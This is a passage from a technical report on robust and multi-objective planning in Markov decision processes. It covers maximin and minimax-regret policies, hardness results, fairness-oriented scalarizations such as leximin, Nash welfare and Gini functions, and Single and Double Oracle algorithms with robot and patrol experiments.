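If rewards depend on the next state, and both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain, the expected reward is a sum of products of unknown rewards and unknown probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that these products can make the problem NP-hard even if only one state is uncertain and the agent has no decisions to make.

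His reduction is from the clique problem. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has a clique of at least k points. Let A be the network's adjacency matrix, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if points i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. The planning problem has a starting state and one further state for each point. The adversary chooses a probability distribution x over the points. The agent then moves to point j with probability xⱼ, receives the reward

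−(Ax)ⱼ,

and gets nothing afterwards. The number (Ax)ⱼ is the total probability that x gives to the neighbours of j.

The pair (x, −Ax) depends linearly on x, so the possible pairs form a polytope. The set is also s-rectangular, because only the starting state is uncertain. But the expected reward multiplies the two parts together:

Σⱼ xⱼ · (−(Ax)ⱼ) = −xᵀAx.

By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the maximum of xᵀAx over all distributions x is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. The worst-case return is therefore −1 + 1/ω, which is at most −1 + 1/k exactly when the network has a clique of at least k points.

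If three points are all linked to each other, the adversary does best to give each one probability 1/3. Each point's neighbours then have a total probability of 2/3, so the return is −2/3. If one link is missing, the largest clique has two points. The lowest return the adversary can force is then −1/2, which it can do by putting probability 1/2 on each of two linked points.

The adversary benefits from concentrating probability on a clique because moving probability to a point also lowers the rewards at that point's neighbours. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, uncertain rewards are not multiplied by uncertain transition probabilities. A convex, s-rectangular set of rewards and transitions then has the same good properties as one with uncertain transitions alone. According to Grand-Clément, most papers on the combined problem make this assumption. He credits OpenAI's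 ChatGPT with finding this proof and the one for a single shared factor.

### Minimax regret

In terms of occupancy measures, minimax regret minimizes

max over r in R of [ V*(r) − ⟨μ, r⟩ ],

where V*(r) is the best possible return under r.

For a finite list of reward functions, this is hardly more work than maximin. The planner first solves K ordinary MDPs to find the constants V*(r₁), …, V*(r_K), and then solves

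minimize δ
subject to

- δ ≥ V*(rₖ) − ⟨μ, rₖ⟩, for every candidate k
- the flow constraints on μ
- μ ≥ 0.

Rescaling one candidate's rewards can move the maximin and minimax-regret policies in opposite directions. Suppose we double every reward under candidate 2 in the running example. If the agent takes a with probability p, its returns are 2 − p/2 and 1 + 3p, so the maximin policy has p = 2/7. The best possible returns are now 2 and 4, so the regrets are p/2 and 3 − 3p, and the minimax-regret policy has p = 6/7. Doubling the rewards raises the returns under candidate 2, so that candidate counts for less under maximin, but it also raises the regrets, so the candidate counts for more under minimax regret.

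For a polytope of reward functions, minimax regret is much harder to compute than maximin. A fixed policy's regret is the optimal value V*(r), which is the maximum of many linear functions of r, minus the policy's own value, which is linear in r. Regret is therefore convex in r, and finding the policy's largest regret requires maximizing a convex function over the polytope, while maximin only requires minimizing a linear one.

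A convex function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner, so a polytope with few corners is no harder to handle than a finite list of reward functions. But a polytope can have exponentially many corners, and a search that moves to better neighbouring corners can get stuck at a local maximum. According to Regan and Boutilier, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general.

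In their 2009 paper, Regan and Boutilier solve the problem exactly by building up a list of reward functions. They find the best policy for the current list, search the whole polytope for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list. They repeat these steps until no reward function gives the policy more regret than those already on the list, which means the policy is optimal. This usually takes few rounds, but each search is a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for every action in every state, and these searches take nearly all the computing time.

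### Nondominated policies

In 2010 they replaced that search with many small linear programs. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. Regret compares the agent's policy with the best policy for some reward function r in R, and that best policy is always nondominated. A planner with a list of the nondominated policies can therefore solve one linear program for each, to find the reward function under which that policy beats the agent's policy by the most.

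To build the list, the planner starts with one nondominated policy and considers small changes to it, such as taking a different action once in the starting state. For each change, the planner solves a linear program to look for a reward function in R under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the planner solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy. Regan and Boutilier prove that the list is complete once no change to any policy on it yields such a reward function. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the finished list, so the method is slow only when there are many nondominated policies.

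The length of the list depends mostly on how many numbers it takes to describe the reward function. In one set of random problems, the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state. The average number of nondominated policies grew only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. Regan and Boutilier then kept 64 states and varied the number of reward parameters:

| Reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
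|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list is often enough. If, for every r in R, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best return, then the planner's policy has a maximum regret within 2ε of the minimum. In tests with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours on average, and each regret computation then took less than 0.4 seconds. This suits preference elicitation, because the planner can prepare the list in advance and then compute regret quickly while a user waits.

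### Regret with a few deterministic policies

Lutz and colleagues study planners that prepare a few deterministic policies in advance. They prove that minimizing regret is NP-hard even when the planner prepares only one, using a reduction from the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses. Each clause becomes a candidate model, and the agent's action in each state makes one variable true or false. The agent earns a reward in a model as soon as one of its choices satisfies that model's clause. A policy with zero regret in every model therefore corresponds to an assignment that satisfies all the clauses.

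The models in this proof differ in their transitions, but the problem is also hard when only the rewards differ. In the 3-Partition construction, the agent could get a return of 1 under any candidate if it knew which terminal state gives zero reward. Its regret under each candidate is therefore 1 minus its return, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest return.

Lutz and colleagues solve the problem exactly with a branch-and-bound search. One part of the search divides the models into groups that will share a policy, and another narrows down the actions each policy may take. To decide whether to pursue a partly specified policy, the algorithm solves each model in the group separately with the actions that remain. A shared policy can't do better than these separate solutions, so if they already have more regret than the best policy found so far, the algorithm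 abandons that branch.

With a limit of five minutes per problem, the new algorithm proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 test problems for the single-policy version, and an existing mixed-integer program did so on three. On a machine-maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 candidate models, the new algorithm finished in 9 seconds. The mixed-integer program found an equally good policy but was still far from proving it optimal when time ran out. The 18 models differ only in the costs of repair and replacement, so the linear program above would solve this problem directly if the policy could randomize.

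### Tractable and hard cases

In the table, "polynomial" allows for rounding where the exact answer may be irrational, and "evaluate" means computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy.

| Uncertain part of the model | Policies and criterion | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, finite list or polytope, coupled or not | Randomized, maximin | Polynomial |
| Rewards, budget of deviations | Randomized, maximin | Polynomial |
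| Rewards, two candidates | Deterministic, maximin or regret | NP-hard |
| One terminal reward, two steps | Deterministic, maximin | Strongly NP-hard, but almost a fifth of the optimum is achievable in polynomial time |
| Many terminal rewards, more steps | Deterministic, maximin | NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor |
| Rewards, finite list | Randomized, regret | Polynomial |
| Rewards, polytope | Randomized, regret | NP-hard, but polynomial if there are few nondominated policies |
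| Transitions, rectangular polytope | Maximin | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Transitions, coupled polytope | Maximin | NP-hard even to evaluate |
| Transitions, budget fixed in advance | Maximin | NP-hard |
| Transitions, adaptive budget with visible deviations | Maximin | Polynomial |
| Rewards and transitions, s-rectangular polytope, rewards depend on the next state | Maximin | NP-hard even to evaluate |

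## The minimum as a way of combining several objectives

The linear program for a finite list of reward functions is the same whether the K functions are rival guesses about one goal or K goals that all matter, as with the three judges in the welding contest. If they all matter, the problem is a multi-objective MDP. Each policy has a vector of returns, one per objective, and a planner who wants a single best policy needs a scalarization, a function that turns this vector into one number to maximize. The minimum, weighted sums and products are all scalarizations, but they make different assumptions about how the objectives compare.

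### Which policies the minimum can pick

One policy Pareto dominates another if its return is at least as high for every objective and higher for at least one. It strictly dominates the other if its return is higher for every objective. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no policy strictly dominates it.

Grand-Clément proves four statements about maximin policies, assuming that the achievable return vectors form a closed and bounded set:

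- Every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal.
- At least one maximin policy is Pareto optimal.
- A maximin policy need not be Pareto optimal.
- A Pareto-optimal policy need not be maximin.

The first statement holds because a policy with a higher return than a maximin policy for every objective would also have a higher minimum return, which is impossible. For the third statement, he uses the two-model problem in which the agent can leave its starting state once. Taking a₁ and then a₂ returns 1 in model 1 and 2 in model 2. Taking a₁ twice before trying a₂ returns only 1 in model 2, but both policies have a minimum return of 1, so the maximin criterion ranks them equally.

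In the running example, taking a more often raises the return under candidate 2 and lowers it under candidate 1. Every value of p, the probability of taking a, therefore gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but only p = 3/4 gives a maximin policy.

Weighted sums leave out fewer policies. If all the weights are positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. When all the objectives share the same transition probabilities, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. Take a Pareto-optimal policy with returns V₁*, …, V_K*. No policy whose returns are all at least this high can have a higher total, so this policy maximizes V₁ + … + V_K subject to Vₖ ≥ Vₖ* for every k. Let λₖ ≥ 0 be the dual multiplier on the constraint for objective k. The policy then maximizes the unconstrained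 sum of (1 + λₖ)Vₖ, whose weights are all positive.

However, it may only tie for best, as the maximin policy does in the running example. If the objectives have different transition probabilities, even maximizing an equally weighted sum of two returns is NP-hard.

### Breaking ties

A planner can avoid dominated policies by choosing the maximin policy with the highest total return. No policy can dominate this one, because a dominating policy would have at least as high a minimum and a higher total, so it would have been chosen instead. Finding the policy requires a second linear program, which maximizes the total subject to every return being at least the maximin value. A weighted sum with any positive weights can replace the total. A planner who has probabilities for the candidates but does not trust them much could use them as the weights, since the weights cannot lower the guaranteed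 minimum.

A single program can find a policy that is both maximin and Pareto-optimal by maximizing t + ε(V₁ + … + V_K) for a small positive ε. Any positive ε gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but if ε is too large, the policy is no longer maximin. In the running example, the total return is 2.5 + p, and the agent still chooses p = 3/4 as long as ε is below 1/2.

The leximin rule instead breaks ties in the lowest return by choosing the policy with the higher second-lowest return, then the higher third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. This can give a different result from choosing the highest total. Between policies with returns of (1, 2, 9) and (1, 4, 4), the first has the higher total, but leximin selects the second. If each objective represents a different person, leximin seems the more natural choice, since it keeps giving priority to whoever is worse off.

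Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) describe the usual algorithm in *Leximin Approximation*. It first finds the maximin value z₁ and identifies the saturated objectives, those whose returns cannot exceed z₁ while all the others stay at z₁ or above. It then requires a return of at least z₁ for each saturated objective and maximizes the lowest return among the rest. It repeats this until every objective is saturated. For the linear program in this report's basic problem, at least one objective becomes saturated in each round, so K rounds are enough. The worst-case weights help identify saturated objectives, because an objective with positive weight is always saturated.

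Rounding errors can break this algorithm. Suppose two returns can add up to at most 1, so the right answer is 0.5 each, but the solver reports 0.49. Either return could then rise to 0.51 while the other stayed at 0.49, so neither looks saturated and the algorithm may never stop. Hartman and colleagues use an alternative that always stops, and they prove a bound on its error. If the solver always gets at least 90% of the best value, no other solution can match the result's lowest few returns and exceed its next-lowest return by more than about 12%.

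Neither way of breaking ties lets a large gain in some objectives make up for a small loss in the worst one. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) points out that leximin ranks returns of (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), which is debatable.

### Lowest expected return or expected lowest return

So far, the agent has averaged over chance before taking the minimum. It could instead take the minimum at the end of each run and then average. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent through one of two rooms. One room gives a reward of (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1). Both lead to the same hall, where the agent chooses between the same two rewards and the run ends. Rewards are undiscounted.

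| Choice in the hall | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either payment, by a fair coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whichever payment it has not received | 1 | 1 |

With a coin toss in the hall, each objective gets an expected total of 1, so the minimum of the expectations is 1. But half of the runs end with (2, 0) or (0, 2), where the minimum is 0. Without remembering the room, the agent cannot get an expected minimum above 0.5, whatever probabilities it uses, but if it remembers, it can end every run with (1, 1).

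The minimum of the expected returns is an example of scalarized expected return, and the expected minimum is an example of expected scalarized return. For the minimum, or any other concave function, the expected scalarized return never exceeds the scalarized expected return. The two can also favour different policies. In the running example, a run has a positive minimum only when the agent takes b in A, so the expected minimum is (1 − p)/2. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum always takes b, while the maximin policy usually takes a.

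*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a gamble and a safe option. At γ = 0.9, the safe option always returns 9 for each of two objectives. The gamble has an expected return of 13.5 for each objective, but in any single run the return for one of them is zero. Scalarizing the expected returns favours the gamble, whereas scalarizing each run's returns favours the safe option.

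The right order for taking the minimum and the expectation depends on what the minimum is for. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about averages, with a patient who will have a treatment only once. In the welding contest, if a robot's performance varies and the judges mark a single attempt, its designers should care more about the expected minimum.

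When an agent does not know its reward function, the two objectives again differ in when the adversary moves. With the minimum of expected returns, the adversary has to choose a candidate reward function before the run. With the expected minimum, it can wait until the run is over and choose the candidate that gives the outcome the lowest return. The expected minimum is therefore too pessimistic if a single reward function is correct throughout.

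A planner could also take the minimum at every step, which is the same as planning with the pointwise minimum of the reward functions. More generally, scalarizing each step makes sense when a bad combination of rewards causes immediate harm. Mertens and colleagues argue that a problem can require several of these timescales at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks that involve toxic substances, and harm rises steeply above a dose of about 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker gets an average dose of 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is safe on any one day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Giving the task to a colleague on some days would reduce this total, but the colleague would get an average dose of 28 or 56 on those days. A schedule based only on daily doses or only on monthly doses therefore fails to account for one of these harms.

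### Keeping a tally of rewards

Memory doesn't help an agent maximize the minimum of expected returns, but it can help maximize the expected minimum, which also depends on how the returns vary together within a run. In the hall, the agent's best action depends on what it has already received.

The remedy is to make the accumulated reward vector part of the state. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the agent can then work backwards as usual. Let R be the discounted reward vector so far, t the number of steps left out of T, and W the scalarization. The best achievable expected value satisfies

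V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1),

with V(s, R, 0) = W(R). Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, turn this into an ordinary problem with one reward function by paying the agent W(R + r) − W(R) at each step, where r is the discounted reward vector for that step. These payments add up to W of the final total if W(0) = 0. In the hall, the agent gets 1 for completing the pair and 0 for receiving the same payment twice.

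With discounting, two runs that earn the same rewards in a different order usually end up with different totals, so the number of possible tallies, and with it the size of the state space, can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Peng, Tian and Fain therefore round the tally down to a grid. Suppose a run has 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 for each objective. Rounding to multiples of 0.01 at every step lowers any total by at most 1, so the resulting policy's expected minimum is within 1 of the best possible. But this can require 10⁸ tallies per state for two objectives and 10¹² for three, so the method is practical only for a few objectives.

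In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that goes through a list of items and gives each one to one of several users. They prove that maximizing the expected geometric mean of the users' totals is hard even to approximate to better than a certain constant factor, although nothing in the environment is random. The expected minimum is hard to maximize for a similar reason. If two users agree on the value of each item, the agent has to decide whether the items can be split into two sets of equal total value. To maximize the lowest expected return instead, the agent only has to toss a coin for each item.

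An agent that ignores the tally can do very badly. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and every other user gets 1. An agent with memory can leave out the user who already has a reward, so that everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, it picks that user with probability only 1/n, and otherwise the user it leaves out gets nothing.

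Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent that relies on a tally of its rewards must still observe them after training, unlike an agent with a single reward function. This is a problem when, for example, a robot trains in a laboratory where thermal cameras and motion sensors measure its rewards, then works in a home that has neither.

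The agent can keep the tally itself if the reward vectors are known functions of the states and actions it sees, as they are in the two rooms. It doesn't need to know which candidate is correct. It can do without a tally if it has the same total whenever it reaches a given state, or if all the reward comes at the end of the run, as in the running example.

The problem arises when the rewards also depend on something the agent cannot see. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but the model can predict only an average. Suppose the agent cannot tell the two rooms apart, so the model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for both. Suppose also that a safe route gives a total of (0.75, 0.75). An agent that can see its rewards should go through the rooms, which gives an expected minimum of 1. An agent that relies on the model should take the safe route, since the rooms would give it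 only 0.5. Training with real rewards and then switching to predicted ones would produce the wrong policy, so the agent should train with the predictions from the start.

### Scale and zero point

The minimum compares returns across objectives, so it matters how each objective is measured. In the running example, adding 2 to every return under candidate 2 moves the best p from 3/4 to 0. More generally, if we add c, the two returns are equal when

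2 − p/2 = 1/2 + 3p/2 + c, or p = 3/4 − c/2.

As c increases from −1/2 to 3/2, p falls from 1 to 0, so every policy in the example is maximin for some choice of zero point. Multiplying candidate 2's rewards by c instead has a similar effect. The best p is then (4 − c)/(1 + 3c), which falls from 1 to 0 as c increases from 3/4 to 4.

The zero point matters just as much in larger problems, because someone who can set the zero points can make any weakly Pareto-optimal policy maximin. If we choose such a policy and subtract its return for each objective from every policy's return for that objective, the chosen policy's lowest return becomes 0. No other policy's lowest return can be above 0, because that policy would strictly dominate the chosen one.

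Zero points can also shift by accident. Designers often use reward shaping, adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this may no longer be safe with a nonlinear scalarization, and suggests treating the shaping reward as a separate objective. The usual safe form of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ scores how promising a state is. In a run that never ends, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. With a single reward function, this doesn't change which policy is best. But using a different Φ for each candidate reward function shifts their returns by different amounts, which can change the maximin policy.

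Rescaling each objective so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1 is one possible fix, but it makes the answer depend on bad options that the agent would never choose. In the running example, the rescaled returns are 1 − p and p, so the best p is 1/2. Suppose the agent in A could also take an action that gives −3 under candidate 1 and 1 under candidate 2. This action is never better than b, but it lowers candidate 1's worst return from 1.5 to 0. The rescaled returns become 1 − p/4 and p, and the best p rises to 4/5. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the zero points, but it still depends on scale.

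### Nash welfare

The Nash welfare of a policy is the product of its returns, or their geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same way. Multiplying one objective's rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's product by that constant, so the ranking does not change. In the running example, the product is

(2 − p/2)(1/2 + 3p/2),

which increases with p all the way to p = 1. An agent that maximizes it always takes a. It gives up 0.125 of the return under candidate 1, compared with the maximin policy, to gain 0.375 under candidate 2.

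Fan and colleagues tested this invariance in a simulation where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. An agent that maximized a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When they raised the reward for swords to correct this, it switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept gathering roughly the same mix.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, derive Nash welfare from four axioms:

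- A policy that Pareto dominates another gets a higher score.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratios between their returns for each objective.
- Swapping the objectives' labels makes no difference.
- Between a better and a worse policy, some mixture of the two scores the same as any policy ranked between them.

If the agent has at least four actions in each state, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, up to transformations that preserve the ranking. The minimum violates the first two. Nash welfare can also violate the first when a return is zero, because returns of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of zero.

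The case for Nash welfare depends mainly on the ratio axiom, which makes sense only if each objective has a meaningful zero. Nash welfare needs nonnegative returns, and adding a constant to one objective can change the best policy. Adding 2 to every return under candidate 2 leaves the best p at 1, but adding 4 moves it to 1/2. Nash welfare suits objectives that have a natural zero but no common unit. If the objectives are rival estimates of the same sum of money, ignoring their differences in scale would discard information.

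Mandal and Gan also prove that with n objectives, the Nash policy gives each objective at least 1/n of its return under the maximin policy. Let Nᵢ be the returns of the Nash policy and Vᵢ those of any other policy. Moving slightly from N towards V cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, so Σᵢ (Vᵢ − Nᵢ)/Nᵢ ≤ 0, and therefore Σᵢ Vᵢ/Nᵢ ≤ n. The terms of this sum are nonnegative, so each Vᵢ is at most nNᵢ. This holds for any policy V, so the Nash policy in fact gives each objective at least 1/n of its highest possible return.

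### Gini functions

Generalized Gini functions sort the returns from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum, with smaller weights on higher returns. If all weights are positive, the best policy is Pareto optimal. Weng notes that the function approaches the minimum as every weight but the first goes to zero, and leximin as the weights become very unequal. In the running example, the agent uses the maximin policy if the weight on the lower return is above 3/4, and always takes a if it is below 3/4.

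Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that a Gini function is the minimum of the weighted sums obtained by assigning the weights to the objectives in every possible order. Maximizing a Gini function of expected returns is therefore itself a maximin problem, whose candidates are weighted averages of the original reward functions. With 10 objectives, there are more than 3.6 million orders, but the planner doesn't need to list them. The sum of the j lowest returns equals the maximum over q of

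jq − Σₖ max{q − Vₖ, 0},

and a Gini function is a sum of such terms with positive weights. For 10 objectives, this takes only 110 extra variables in a linear program.

Tracking past rewards cannot improve the best achievable value of a Gini function of expected returns, because stationary policies already achieve every possible return vector. Siddique and colleagues say that tracking makes policies fairer, but they prove only that the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best one without. In their example, an agent that has received (10, 0) must choose between (0, 10) and (5, 5). If it considers only future rewards, it wrongly picks (5, 5). A replanning agent makes the same mistake when it ignores the rewards it has already earned, but a stationary policy computed from the start avoids it.

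The table shows the best p in the running example under four rules. The Gini function weights the lower return by 0.8 and the higher one by 0.2.

| Rule | Original rewards | Candidate 2's rewards doubled | 2 added under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3/4 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Gini | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unweighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling candidate 2's rewards lowers the best p under the minimum but raises it under the Gini function, because each gain under candidate 2 is larger. The best p under the sum never depends on the rewards' zero points, but it does depend on their scale. If candidate 2's rewards were less than a third as large, the best p under the sum would be 0.

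### Lorenz dominance

A planner who does not want to commit to particular weights can use Lorenz dominance to rule out unfair policies and leave the final choice open. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, sort a policy's returns from lowest to highest and form the running totals

(V₍₁₎, V₍₁₎ + V₍₂₎, …, V₍₁₎ + … + V₍K₎).

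One policy Lorenz dominates another if the running totals of its returns, added from lowest to highest, Pareto dominate the other's. For example, returns of (5, 3) Lorenz dominate (8, 0) because their running totals are (3, 8) and (0, 8). Moving some return from a better-off objective to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, always gives a vector that Lorenz dominates the original.

In the example, the running totals are the lower return and the sum of both returns, 2.5 + p. Raising p increases both until p = 3/4, so every policy with a lower p is dominated. Above 3/4, raising p reduces the lower return but increases the sum, so the undominated policies run from p = 3/4, the maximin policy, to p = 1, which has the highest sum. Lorenz dominance rules out three quarters of the Pareto-optimal policies here without any weights, but like the minimum, it requires returns on a common scale.

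Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ for planners who find this too strict. The rule is Lorenz dominance at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 it only sorts the returns before checking for Pareto dominance, so (4, 2) dominates (1, 3) because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. The set of undominated policies never shrinks as λ rises, and it stays within the Pareto-optimal set. They used the method to plan transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with the benefit to each group of residents as an objective. It did better than common multi-objective methods, particularly when there were many groups.

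## Solving large problems by repeated best responses

The finest map in McMahan and colleagues' robot problem has 269 × 226 cells, and the robot can move in 16 directions from each cell. The linear program has 972,704 occupancy variables, and just storing 32 candidate cost functions takes about 236 megabytes. With a single known cost function, however, the problem is a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves quickly.

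A best-response oracle is a routine that returns an optimal policy for one fixed reward function. A planner can average the K candidate reward functions into one, using any weights, and pass the result to the oracle, so a search for the worst-case weights adjusts only K numbers. A best response to the worst-case weights may still have a poor worst case, so the methods below keep the policies they find and mix them at the end.

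### The Single Oracle algorithm

The first method of McMahan and colleagues applies Benders decomposition, a technique from 1962 for splitting up certain linear programs. Restated for rewards, it works as follows:

1. Start with any weights w, such as equal ones, and an empty list of policies.
2. Average the candidates with these weights and call the oracle. Add the policy it returns to the list, along with the policy's K returns.
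3. Find the weights under which the best policy on the list does as badly as possible.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

Step 3 is a small linear program:

minimize z
subject to

- z ≥ Σₖ wₖ V(π, rₖ), for every policy π on the list
- w₁ + … + w_K = 1, and wₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

It has K + 1 variables and one main inequality per listed policy, however many states the MDP has.

Each round gives two bounds on the maximin value. The oracle's return under the mixed reward function is an upper bound for any weights in the dual program. The optimal z is a lower bound because some mixture of the listed policies guarantees it, and the dual variables of the small program give the probabilities in that mixture. The planner can stop when the bounds are within ε of each other, because that mixture is then within ε of optimal.

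In the running example, the algorithm calls the oracle three times:

| Round | Weights | Oracle's policy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | Always a | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | Always b | 2 | 1.625 |
| 3 | (3/4, 1/4) | Either (a tie) | 1.625 | 1.625 |

The final mixture is "always a" with probability 3/4 and "always b" with probability 1/4. The lower bound never falls, because the list only grows. The upper bound can rise, as it does in round 2, so the planner keeps the lowest upper bound found so far.

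The algorithm must finish because there are finitely many deterministic policies. McMahan notes in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006) that in the worst case it could add all of them, which might take exponentially many rounds.

### The Double Oracle algorithm

The Single Oracle algorithm must hold every candidate reward function in memory. Suppose an opponent can place two sensors at any two of 100 positions. If a cell carries the same penalty whether one sensor or both can see it, the planner can't treat the sensors separately, so each of the 4,950 pairs of positions is a separate candidate. On the finest map, these candidates would take up about 38 gigabytes.

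The Double Oracle algorithm also builds up the list of candidates as it goes, using a second oracle that finds the worst reward function for a given mixture of policies. It starts with one policy and one candidate, then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small matrix game in which both sides may use only what is on their lists. This gives a mixture of policies and weights on the listed candidates.
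2. Find the best of all policies against those weights. Its return is an upper bound on the maximin value.
3. Find the worst of all candidates for that mixture of policies. The mixture's return under it is a lower bound.
4. Add the new policy and the new candidate to the lists.

Again, the planner can stop once the bounds are close enough. If neither oracle finds anything new, the bounds are equal. The best policy against the weights is already on the list, so it can't earn more than the value of the small game. Likewise, the worst candidate is already on its list, so it can't lower the return below that value.

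The second oracle doesn't need a list of all the candidates. For a polytope of reward functions, it can be a linear program that returns a corner.

Unlike in the Single Oracle algorithm, the lower bound can fall. If the lists in the running example start with "always a" and candidate 1, the lower bound goes from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 1.625. In the second round the agent switches entirely to b, because candidate 2 is not yet on the list.

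### The robot experiments

McMahan and colleagues tested both algorithms on a map of a university hall, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles for laser tag. They divided the map into cells between 10 and 50 cm wide. From each cell, the robot could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or to any of the eight cells that are two steps away in one direction and one to the side. These 16 directions keep path lengths on the grid close to real distances.

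A straight step to the next cell cost 1. Being seen added a cost of 20 next to a sensor, and this extra cost fell steadily to 10 at the edge of the sensor's range. Dijkstra's algorithm served as the robot's oracle, and the opponent's oracle checked every candidate. According to McMahan, the experiments stopped when the bounds were within 0.005 of each other, a tiny gap compared with the cost of one step. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full linear program to CPLEX, a commercial solver.

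| Grid | Candidate cost functions | Full linear program | Double Oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | Not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

With 32 candidates, the number of rounds stayed at about 15 even when the grid had 25 times as many cells. The number of rounds increased with the number of candidates, but much less than proportionally.

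The times come from a 1 GHz Pentium III computer with 512 megabytes of memory, which was modest even in 2003. The largest speed-up in the table, a factor of 476, is partly due to CPLEX running short of memory. The Double Oracle times also leave out some of the overhead of calling CPLEX. On the smallest grid, where memory was not a problem, the algorithm was still 12 to 30 times faster. Current computers and solvers would reduce all these times and might change the ratios.

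Double Oracle was faster than Single Oracle on every problem, especially those with many candidates, mainly because it had to represent fewer cost functions. Finding the robot's paths took at least 90% of the total time, so a faster path planner would speed up the whole method almost in proportion. Because the robot's moves always succeeded, these tests don't show how well the method works with random transitions, where each best response takes longer to compute.

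### Patrols and other planning problems

*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) combines Double Oracle with general-purpose planning software, which takes a task description in a standard language and returns the lowest-cost sequence of actions that completes the task. The user only has to add a list of cost functions that an adversary can choose from.

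In one example, a ranger patrols a park with nine locations while a poacher sets a snare in one of them. The ranger can make at most seven moves per patrol, and missing the snare is penalized far more heavily than any amount of walking. The best plan is to toss a fair coin to choose between two loops that together cover every location, which saves half the animals. In a second version, a snare left in place catches an animal 70% of the time at one attractive location and 30% of the time elsewhere. The ranger then chooses randomly among four routes, and the poacher catches an animal on about 16% of days.

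The game isn't quite zero-sum, because the poacher doesn't care how far the ranger walks. But the poacher's choice doesn't affect that distance, so both sides' best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game.

With the best of three planner settings, the software found at least one plan for 146 test problems within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. Double Oracle solved the adversarial version of 125 of them within the same limits. The patrol problems it solved took 18 rounds on average and 60 at most. One with 21 locations took 54 rounds and ended with a mixture of 14 plans. The planner tended to slow down in later rounds. Horčík and colleagues attribute this to the mixed cost functions, because search is often harder when actions have many different costs. A planner's speed on the original candidate cost functions may therefore not predict its speed on mixtures of them.

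### Games that take exponentially many rounds

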